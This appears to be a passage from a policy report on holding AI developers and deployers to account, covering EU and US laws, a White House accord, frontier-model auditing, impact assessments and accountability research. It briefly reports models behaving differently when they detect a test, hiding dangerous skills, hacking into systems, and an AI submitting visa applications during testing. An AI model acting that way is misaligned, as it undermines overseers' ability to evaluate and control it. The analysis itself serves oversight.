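The EU AI Act's main rules for companies that develop general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. These companies must document their models, give the documents to the European Commission's AI Office on request, and tell the businesses that build on a model what it can and cannot do. Companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

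The Commission can also question a developer and evaluate its model directly, or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Act allows the Commission to request access to the model through the interface customers use or other technical means, including the source code. No American regulator has a comparable general power over AI developers.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. Under its chapter on safety and security, a company writes a framework for managing risks and sends the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. The company must also have outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter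 on safety and security. Companies outside the code have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they meet them.

### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists its main requirements as safety frameworks, incident reporting, internal governance and whistleblower protections. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish their safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

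*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains the reasoning behind the law. Lawmakers risk locking in bad policies if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those safeguards and gives public bodies some power to check it. The evidence is meant to help lawmakers write better rules later.

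SB 53 is weaker on checking companies' disclosures than on requiring them. A bill vetoed in 2024, SB 1047, would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year. After the veto, Governor Gavin Newsom convened the working group whose ideas shaped SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Under the new law, companies must describe how they use outside assessors but need not commission an audit. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without a strong audit requirement the state may catch only egregious violations. This is plausible, because the attorney general can hardly prove that a company ignored its own framework without seeing what happened inside it.

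New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Penalties rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has gone further on audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI companies to undergo independent audits every year and write plans for reducing risks (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes the act as part of a push by the states to create a national framework without waiting for Congress.

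An American who is refused a loan has to rely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, rather than any of these three laws, to find out why. The Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, whether or not they used AI.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and use, including for signs that they hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator assesses it independently. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other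 three layers and makes sure problems get fixed.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed to some with the government's AI task force, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and should have announced how it will introduce its controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

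The accord creates no legal duties. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The auditor's report goes to the company's own board, so the accord mostly sets up accountability inside the company. This has some value because a board can dismiss a chief executive, but the board also answers to shareholders who may want the next model released quickly.

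The task force also acts as a kind of forum. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force then told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It can embarrass a company and may influence whether the government buys from that company, but the accord gives the task force no power to fine anyone.

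State law could make parts of the accord enforceable. If a company included the promised audit in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53 and then didn't carry it out, California's attorney general could argue that the company had broken its own framework.

### Bills before Congress

Congress has passed no comparable law. By mid-September 2026, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The same week, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits.

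Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three most serious proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. They would do this in different ways:

- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.
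- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act call it a floor and not a ceiling in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office.

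The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, and Hashim considers it the strongest. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would not apply for 18 months. Any of the three proposals that has not passed by the time a new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to start again.

### The regimes compared

| Regime and status in early December 2026 | Who must answer | To whom | About what | Consequence |
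|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22: in force | Whoever controls an automated decision about a person | The person, data protection authorities and courts | How they used the person's data to reach the result | Up to €20 million or 4 percent of turnover, and compensation |
| AI Act, high-risk systems: postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers and deployers | National authorities, and the person affected | Documentation, logs, human oversight, serious incidents, the AI's role in a decision | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
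| AI Act, general-purpose models: in force | Developers | The Commission's AI Office, and businesses using the model | Documentation, and for the riskiest models also tests and incidents | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
| SB 53, California: in force | Developers of the largest models | The public, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general | Safety frameworks and critical incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
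| RAISE Act, New York: due on 1 January 2027 | Large developers | The public and a new state office | Safety frameworks and incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord: voluntary | Six companies | Their own boards, with a government task force watching | Controls on their models | None in law |
| SAFE AI Act: proposal | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside the company | Whether models meet federal standards | A blocked release, civil penalties, liability to third parties |
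| MONITOR Act: proposal | Frontier developers | A federal regulator, using independent testers | Whether a model is fit for release | No approval |
| FRONTIER Act: proposal | Frontier developers | A federal regulator, using independent testers | Results of evaluations | A blocked release if the model is dangerous |

Of the regimes in the table, only the GDPR now lets a private individual demand an explanation of a decision about her. The public can read the documents that SB 53 makes companies publish but has no right to ask about them. Even a regulator with strong powers may lack the staff to use them, so the accord and two of the bills rely on outside auditors or testers.

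### What an auditor can establish

Suppose an AI company claims that it has effective controls to stop its models from breaking into other people's computer systems. How much an auditor can conclude about that claim depends on what the company lets them see.

An auditor with access only to outputs can give the model thousands of tasks and observe its behaviour. Kun describes a range of designs for such tests, with real or simulated users, and cites Ojewale and others' review of 435 audit tools. One reproducible break-in disproves a claim that the model never does this. A thousand clean results support the claim, but the next task may still trigger the behaviour, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it.

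The auditor can also look for inconsistency. In an example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, a model answers the same clinical question ten times, and the answers fall into three groups, of seven, two and one. They measure the spread with entropy, which is zero if all the answers agree and about 1.10 if three different answers are equally common. Here it is 0.80, a sign that the model may be making things up. The method works on a closed model, but a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also scores zero.

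Access to the model's internals allows stronger tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, lists several forms of this access: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), its raw scores for each possible next word, and permission to modify it. An auditor could retrain a copy to see whether it has hidden dangerous skills, or check its activations for signs that it has recognised a test. The auditor could also confirm that the company supplied the same version that it uses. But tools for reading activations make mistakes, and even a perfect understanding of the model would not reveal whether anyone at the company reads the monitoring system's alerts.

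An auditor needs access to documents and staff to assess a company's procedures. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends access to incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and records of computing power. These could show that managers knew of earlier break-ins, or that somebody overruled a safety team's objection to a release. Records of computing power could also expose a large, undisclosed training run. Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, particularly if the law protects staff who speak openly. None of this proves that the model itself is safe, since a company can follow excellent procedures and still miss a dangerous ability.

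The company's claim is about its controls, which the external auditor is also meant to assess under the White House accord. An auditor who can only send prompts to a finished model cannot assess those controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that an auditor with restricted access may be able to confirm only what a policy is meant to do, not whether it works. It draws on a scheme that divides company information into structural, procedural, operational and technical kinds. Technical information, such as a model's weights, is the most dangerous to share but is necessary for judging the model itself.

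Companies have reason to be careful about giving auditors that access. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that it could lead to leaks, theft or sabotage of assets that matter for national security. This risk is a good reason to make auditors work on the company's premises and computers, but a much weaker reason to withhold meeting notes.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. An auditor who depends on the company for income has a reason to avoid findings that would lose the contract, and the company has a reason to choose a lenient auditor.

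Financial auditing has the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work such as consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress barred auditors of listed companies from selling those clients many other services and required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years. It also made an independent committee of the board responsible for hiring the auditor, and created a public body, funded mainly by a levy on listed companies, to inspect auditors. Congress tried to limit the conflict of interest with these rules, but companies still pay their own auditors.

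The accord's board committee resembles one of these safeguards, but the auditor also needs protection from losing access. An AI company can punish an unwelcome finding by cutting off the auditor's use of its models or refusing to let the auditor publish. A contract signed before the work begins could guarantee both. A stronger arrangement would have a regulator assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that no company could reward a favourable report.

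The field is also small. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one member of its writing group had moved to Anthropic and another to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports under SB 53. A member of its advisory group had joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they do not show that its advice was biased. But auditors will probably come from the same small group of experts, and some will have to assess former colleagues or possible future employers. Rules on disclosing interests and on waiting periods between jobs would help, but they would also exclude some of the few people who can do the work.

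Government evaluators, such as those in the SAFE AI Act, aren't paid by the companies they evaluate. But they may depend on politicians who want their country's companies to win, and government salaries make it hard for them to compete for experts. Letting more than one body examine the most important models would be safer.

California has taken a step towards organising the market for AI assessors. An expert quoted by CIO Dive says the state's framework makes businesses more aware of which assessors they could use, and expects more required audits later. A list of assessors can help a bank find one to hire, but it does not make the assessor independent of the bank.

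### How much assurance an audit gives

Two companies can both announce that they passed an external audit even if one auditor spent a week sending prompts and the other spent six months reading files. Accountants deal with this by stating how much assurance they give. With limited assurance, an auditor reports only that nothing they saw suggested a serious problem. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives an opinion that the claim being audited is correct in all important respects, which takes far more evidence. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* applies this distinction to AI and argues that auditors without a certain minimum of access can give only limited assurance.

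*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a finer scale with four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, an auditor examines a system for a fixed period. At the highest, verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The higher levels generally require deeper access to the model. They would probably cost more and expose more secrets, so they make most sense for the few companies whose models could do the most damage.

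The scale would make audits easier to compare, but a high level means only that the auditor looked thoroughly, and a thorough auditor could be very confident that a company's controls are poor. A low-level audit is better than none if the auditor is candid about the level. But a company might advertise the audit and leave out the level, as the invented bank could advertise its closed complaints.

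A company can meet the accord's deadline of 31 December by hiring an auditor on almost any terms. The contract would have to show which claims the auditor will test, what the auditor may see, who can dismiss the auditor and whether anyone outside the company will read the result. Kun cites the argument that sanctions depend on audit results that a broad audience can understand. By that argument, a report that only the board reads cannot lead to sanctions.

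## What would have to be disclosed about effects on society?

An auditor could confirm that the bank's scoring model is accurate and secure without learning how it has affected loan applicants. A model's effects depend on who uses it, whom they use it on, how often they use it and what it replaces. Rismani and colleagues point out that people can be harmed even when every component of a system works as intended, because the components, the staff and the organisation may interact badly.

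Suppose the model wrongly refuses 2 percent of applicants. A small lender with 500 applications a year would wrongly refuse 10 people, while the invented bank, with 20,000, would wrongly refuse 400. Whether applicants are worse off than before depends on how the bank used to decide. If its credit officers wrongly refused 4 percent, the model has cut wrongful refusals from 800 to 400. If they wrongly refused only 1 percent, it has raised them from 200 to 400. It also matters whether the 400 are spread across the region or live mostly in one district, where local businesses would be harmed too.

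Some effects don't appear in any one bank's figures. When every bank judged applicants in its own way, someone wrongly refused by one could often borrow from another. If all the banks in a region buy the same model, they will probably all make the same mistake.

### What impact assessments cover

An impact assessment is a documented study of whom a system may affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it. Article 27 of the AI Act will require one from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Recital 96 of the Act gives banks as an example of the last group.

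*Article 27*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, will require the bank to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. The bank must identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific risks to them, and explain its human oversight, its complaints procedure and its plans in case something goes wrong. It must do this before it first uses the system, so the assessment is a forecast. The bank must update the assessment when it considers that something has changed, but it never has to measure the results or compare them with its credit officers' earlier decisions. In similar cases, it can rely on an assessment its supplier has already done.

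Deployers will have to comply from 2 December 2027, using a questionnaire that the EU's AI Office is still drafting. The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

The Digital Omnibus lets the bank save work by referring to its data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. *AI Omnibus*, by the European civil-society group ECNL, supports this and welcomes the decision to keep the rights assessment, which some companies wanted to abolish. But it says that, in practice, data protection assessments do not fully cover fundamental rights. A bank that copied too much from one might explain carefully how it stores applicants' data but say little about whether it treats districts equally. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026),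 to which ECNL contributed, argues that the Omnibus as a whole weakens the AI Act.

The bank will also need a way to judge how serious each risk is. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method for EU-funded researchers, though the paper is expert advice and not official guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels, separately for each right, and never averages across rights. A bank using this method therefore can't offset a serious risk of discrimination with a low risk to privacy.

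The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, an American bill which Senator Ron Wyden introduced in June 2025, has the most demanding list. Companies would have to study the process that the AI system replaces, including its known harms. They would also have to compare the system's performance in tests with its performance in use, and evaluate differences by race, sex, age, disability and other characteristics. If a company left a likely harm unaddressed, it would have to record why. It would also have to list what it could not assess, for example because a supplier withheld information.

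The bill has made little progress. A House version followed in September 2025, and LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) shows no action on it since its referral to committee. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse in January 2027. Even if Congress had passed the Senate text, companies might not have had to comply for four years, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have had two years to write the rules, and the rules would have taken effect two years after that.

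Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is already in use, but only federal departments have to complete it. The questionnaire produces a score that places a system on one of four levels, with stricter requirements for outside review and human involvement at higher levels. A department that has taken enough precautions gets a 15 percent reduction in its score, so a system at 54 percent could drop from the third level, which starts just above 50 percent, to the second. This rewards departments for reducing risks, but the reduction depends on their own answers about the precautions they have taken.

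Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year whether their services, including their recommendation algorithms, contribute to risks such as illegal content, discrimination, or harm to elections or children. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025, gives any organisation voluntary guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on individuals and society.

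| | AI Act, Article 27 | US bill | Canada | Digital Services Act | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before first use, with updates | Before and during use | Before use, and after major changes | Yearly, and before risky new features | Throughout the system's life |
| Benefits | No | Intended benefits | Reasons for automating | No | Yes |
| Harms to groups | Predicted | Measured | Predicted, with questions about testing for bias | Systemic risks, including discrimination | Predicted and actual |
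| Consulting affected people | Not required | Required where possible | Asks whom the department consulted | Encouraged | Suggested |
| Outside check | None before use | FTC receives a summary | Review at higher levels | Yearly independent audit | None |

### Which results the public would see

The refused applicant would probably not get to read the bank's assessment. Article 27 requires the bank to send the results to a national authority. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* also requires deployers that register their use of a system in an EU database to include a summary of the assessment's findings. According to the law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), only public bodies and those acting for them must register, though others can choose to. A private bank would therefore not have to file a summary, unlike a city welfare office.

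The American bill would give the public slightly more. Companies would send the FTC a summary of each assessment and keep the rest confidential. The FTC would publish a small part of each summary in a searchable database. The applicant could find out what decision the system makes, where its data came from, how to appeal and what type of measures the bank uses to judge the system's performance. But the database would not have to include the results, so she might learn that the bank compares approval rates across groups without learning the rates.

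Canadian departments must publish their completed assessments. Large platforms must publish their risk assessments and audit reports within three months of receiving the audit, though they can remove confidential information. Researchers approved by a national regulator can also request data from a platform to study systemic risks. This access to data is the strongest of the five arrangements for finding out about actual effects, because outsiders can do their own analysis instead of relying on the company's.

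### What developers and outsiders report now

The most thorough study of current reporting is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025). They collected 186 reports that developers published when they released foundation models, and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They checked all of these for seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

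Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each topic. A 0 meant no mention, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand and interpret the results. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64, with outsiders' reports scoring higher on all seven topics.

The gap partly reflects how Reuel and colleagues found their sources. A developer gets a zero for every topic its report leaves out, but the researchers found the outside evaluations by searching for those topics. An outside paper that tests only for bias apparently does not get zeros for the other six topics, since the average could hardly reach 2.64 if it did. The scores also measure how fully someone reported an evaluation, not its quality. The study is therefore better evidence that developers leave topics out than that outsiders do better research.

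Outsiders also can't supply everything that developers leave out. Only about 8 percent of developers' release reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and outsiders hardly covered them. Outsiders can test a model for bias by prompting it, but they can't learn from its answers how much the developer paid the people who labelled its training data.

Reporting on the environment has fallen sharply. The four models released in the third quarter of 2022 had an average score of 2.25, compared with 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. These are small groups of models from different companies, but the researchers also found declines within individual companies. Bias reporting declined too, though less steadily, since its average rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter they studied.

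Interviews with ten people from companies and non-profit developers suggest some reasons. One called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies avoid for fear of looking bad. Another said that evaluations often happen only if they help a product or "if regulation forces us". Ten people can't represent the whole industry, but their explanations fit the fall in environmental reporting, which developers had already shown they could do.

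Even a developer that scored 3 on everything would reveal little about effects on society. Reuel and colleagues left out inequality, trust, the concentration of power and wider effects on jobs because these depend on how people use a model. Deployers such as the bank hold much of the evidence on them.

### Reports on use, energy and jobs

Some developers voluntarily publish studies of how people use their products. Anthropic's first Economic Index report, from February 2025, matched millions of conversations with Claude to a US government list of job tasks. It found that in about 36 percent of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. Later that year, OpenAI staff and academic economists reported in *How People Use ChatGPT* that the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from about half to more than 70 percent in a year.

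These studies are valuable because hardly anyone else has the data, and Wan and colleagues rank usage and economic impact among the topics companies disclose least about. But the studies describe use, not its effects. A conversation about drafting a contract doesn't show whether the contract was good or whether a paralegal lost work because of it. The companies also decide which questions to study and which results to publish.

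A company can publish a precise energy figure without disclosing its total energy use. In August 2025 Google reported that a median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, but not how many prompts the app received. A billion prompts at that rate would use 240 megawatt-hours, but the true total could be much higher because the median doesn't reflect how much electricity a minority of very demanding prompts use. The French developer Mistral published a more useful figure in July 2025, estimating that training one of its large models and running it for 18 months had caused 20,400 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions.

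In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that training its model had taken between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours, but it gave no such figure in 2025, as Wan and colleagues note. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption for the AI Office, but does not require them to publish it.

Companies disclose even less about jobs. Since 2025, New York State has asked employers that give notice of mass layoffs whether automation played a part. The state relies on employers to admit it, and doesn't ask those that only stop replacing staff who leave. A US Senate bill from November 2025, sponsored by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, would also require large companies to report the positions they leave unfilled because of AI.

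### A list for the bank

Together, these sources suggest ten things to disclose. Article 27 covers the purpose, the scale of use and the people affected. The American bill adds a comparison with the previous process, measured results by group, and a statement of what the organisation could not assess. Reuel and colleagues also cover energy and some kinds of work. Incidents, complaints and remedies belong on the list because they concern people who have already been harmed. Decisions changed as a result of the assessment belong there too, because they show whether it made any difference.

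The table applies the list to the invented bank. Suppose independent experts estimated how many refusals were wrong by re-examining a random sample of 200 refusals from the applicant's district and another 200 from elsewhere.

| What to disclose | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose and scale | Proposes which loans to refuse, a job credit officers used to do; 20,000 applications a year |
| People affected | 5,000 applicants from her district and 15,000 from elsewhere |
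| Benefits by group | A typical decision takes one day instead of nine in both areas |
| Harms by group | Approved 55.6 percent in her district and 75 percent elsewhere, compared with 60 and 74 percent the year before; 12 percent of sampled refusals in her district were wrong, and 5 percent elsewhere |
| Effects on work | 12 credit officers instead of 20; five changed jobs within the bank and three left |
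| Energy use | Very low, as the model is small and simple |
| Incidents | One update used out-of-date credit records for three days |
| Complaints and remedies | 300 complaints, 45 individual replies, nine refusals reversed |
| Uncertainties | The samples are small, and nobody knows how many people were put off applying |
| Decisions changed as a result | None |

The approval rate in the applicant's district has fallen from 81 to 74 percent of the rate elsewhere, which is below the 80 percent rule of thumb. This might worry a regulator, although differences in income and debts between the two areas may explain the gap. The wrong refusals are stronger evidence. If the samples are representative, the bank wrongly refused about 270 people in her district and 190 elsewhere. It reversed nine refusals, so its complaints procedure corrected at most about 2 percent of its mistakes.

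With a sample of 200, the true error rate in her district could plausibly be from 8 to 17 percent, which means about 180 to 380 people. The bank should publish that range with the estimate. Even the low end is far more than nine, so a regulator could ask why the bank had changed nothing without waiting for a more exact figure.

The list would differ for other systems. Energy use hardly matters for a small scoring model, but it would be a major item for the developer of a large language model. That developer would have less to report about individual complaints, because it often doesn't know who its customers' customers are.

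### Can anyone tell what the AI system caused?

One objection to such a list is that an organisation cannot know which effects its AI system caused. Approval rates in the applicant's district might have fallen because a local factory closed. The bank could have tested for this by introducing the system at a random half of its branches first and comparing them with the rest. A factory closure would affect both groups, but the new system would affect only one.

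The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond used a gradual rollout in a similar way in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support workers. Some workers got an AI assistant months before others, so the economists could estimate its effect. They found that workers who had the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average.

The bank could also compare how applicants who just missed the cut-off score and those who just passed are doing two years later. Because the two groups are very similar when they apply, this would show what a refusal does to people near the cut-off. It would not show whether using AI had made refusals more common, so the bank would still need the comparison between branches.

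Effects on a whole economy are much harder to attribute. Brynjolfsson and others reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs. The same year, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the US labour market as a whole. Both findings can be right, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. Economists can still reasonably disagree about how much of the 13 percent fall was caused by AI.

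No single company could settle that question, and a disclosure rule should not require it to. The bank can report when it introduced the system, which tasks the system replaced and how many credit officers it employed before and after. Researchers could then combine reports from many employers. Difficulty with attribution is a good reason to publish the method and uncertainty with an estimate, but it does not justify withholding the number of staff.

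### Who should do the assessing?

A company that assesses itself has an interest in finding little harm. Most of the instruments still rely mainly on self-assessment, and only the Digital Services Act requires an independent audit every year. Platforms choose and pay those auditors, as AI companies do under the White House accord.

Even a fully independent assessor can measure the wrong thing. In *Assembling Accountability*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2021) argue that an "impact" is a measure somebody has constructed to stand in for a harm, and that it may leave out much of what people suffer. They want the people affected to help decide what counts as an impact, and they want a forum with the power to act on the findings.

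The bank's approval rates, for example, cover only people who applied. If residents of the applicant's district have heard that the bank turns everyone down, many won't apply. The approval rate might even rise if only the safest borrowers still apply. A local advice centre would be more likely than the bank's analysts or its auditor to know that people had been put off applying.

Consultation can achieve little, particularly if the bank picks a friendly group and ignores critical ones. The American bill would help by requiring companies to document any financial or legal agreement with the people they consult, and to record which recommendations they rejected and why. Publishing those reasons would make it harder to ignore people quietly, but the bill would keep most of this record confidential and require consultation only "to the extent possible".

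Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection to disclosing a model's effects than to disclosing how it works. A competitor would learn little about the bank's model from its approval rates by district or the number of complaints it received. Privacy can be a problem when a group is very small, but the bank could combine small groups or give those figures only to the regulator.

Companies may also fear that publishing accurate figures will lead to lawsuits. Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection for organisations that report in good faith. This could encourage disclosure, but it should not protect the bank from claims by people it has wrongly refused. A reasonable compromise would spare the bank extra penalties for what it reveals voluntarily but still require it to reconsider the refusals and compensate people for their losses.

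## Does being held to account change conduct?

The invented bank's credit officers spend 40 seconds on each refusal that its AI system proposes. If the bank told them they would have to justify their decisions, they might start reading applicants' files, or they might only get quicker at writing justifications. Psychologists have run many relevant experiments, but there is much less evidence about organisations. Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that researchers have argued for most accountability mechanisms for language-model applications without measuring their effects.

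### When having to justify a judgement improves it

In a typical experiment, a researcher tells some participants, but not others, that they will have to explain their judgements to somebody. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability can reduce errors of judgement, make no difference or make them worse. People thought most carefully if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain it to an audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy, wanted to know how participants had reached their judgements and had a legitimate reason to ask.

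Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice". Someone who knows what the boss thinks can just agree, and someone who has already made a decision tends to defend it. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists studies with conflicting results. In some, people who were held to account gave more realistic probabilities and took more notice of evidence against their own view. In others, they put more money into failing projects or let irrelevant details distract them.

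How accountability affects conduct depends largely on what people have to answer for. A credit officer might answer for how she examined an application (process accountability) or for whether her decisions turned out well (outcome accountability). Laboratory experiments mostly favour process accountability, although one found that outcome accountability worked better on tasks that called for an overall impression instead of step-by-step analysis. Outcomes are also easy to manipulate. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose every year, so they produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance.

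The results for process accountability may not carry over to a bank. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, note that participants in most of these experiments did not know which procedures their evaluators considered good. They had to prepare for any question, so they thought more broadly. Employees usually know which procedure their organisation expects and may follow it even if it is defective. A credit officer who knows that the auditor looks for a signature and a reason code will supply both. If her manager instead picks a few of her cases at random each week and asks how she decided them, she has a reason to read the files.

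### Do accountable people check automated advice?

People rely too much on automation even when they know it makes mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, half with a computerised aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their other instruments were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it missed an average of 2.44 out of six such events, compared with 0.18 for those without an aid. When it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six. The aid still raised their overall score from about 84 to 89 out of 100. Similarly, a bank's AI system could improve lending on average while its officers miss the system's mistakes.

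In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some students accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions on a simulated flight. These students missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong automated instructions than the others.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that holding them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, regardless of what the researchers had told them. But the researchers did not assign that feeling at random, so careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. Pilots are also accountable for their flying in their normal work, so the researchers' instructions may have added little. Credit officers could react the same way to another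 reminder that they are responsible.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment closer to the bank's situation. In it, 93 people, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters and chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard presented as AI rated the applicants. For each job, it overrated two people who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had not recognised. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

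One group received basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. A third read that EU law required them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning. The third group felt more responsible than the basic group, scoring 3.5 against 2.6 on a five-point scale, but checked no more. The group that read about errors checked more. Across the whole experiment, participants who spent longer on the profiles tended to choose better applicants.

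Both longer instructions told people to verify the ratings, so the warning about errors probably made the difference by giving them reason to expect mistakes. The study could reliably detect only medium-sized effects, so it may have missed a small benefit from accountability. Even so, it suggests that the bank should show its officers real mistakes the system has made rather than rely on a notice about their legal duties.

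Consequences may affect conduct more than notices do. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) reports that people used AI advice more appropriately when the stakes were high, and rejected wrong advice more often. Explaining the advice made no difference to this. The experiment varied the stakes but not whether people had to justify their decisions, so it is evidence about only one part of accountability.

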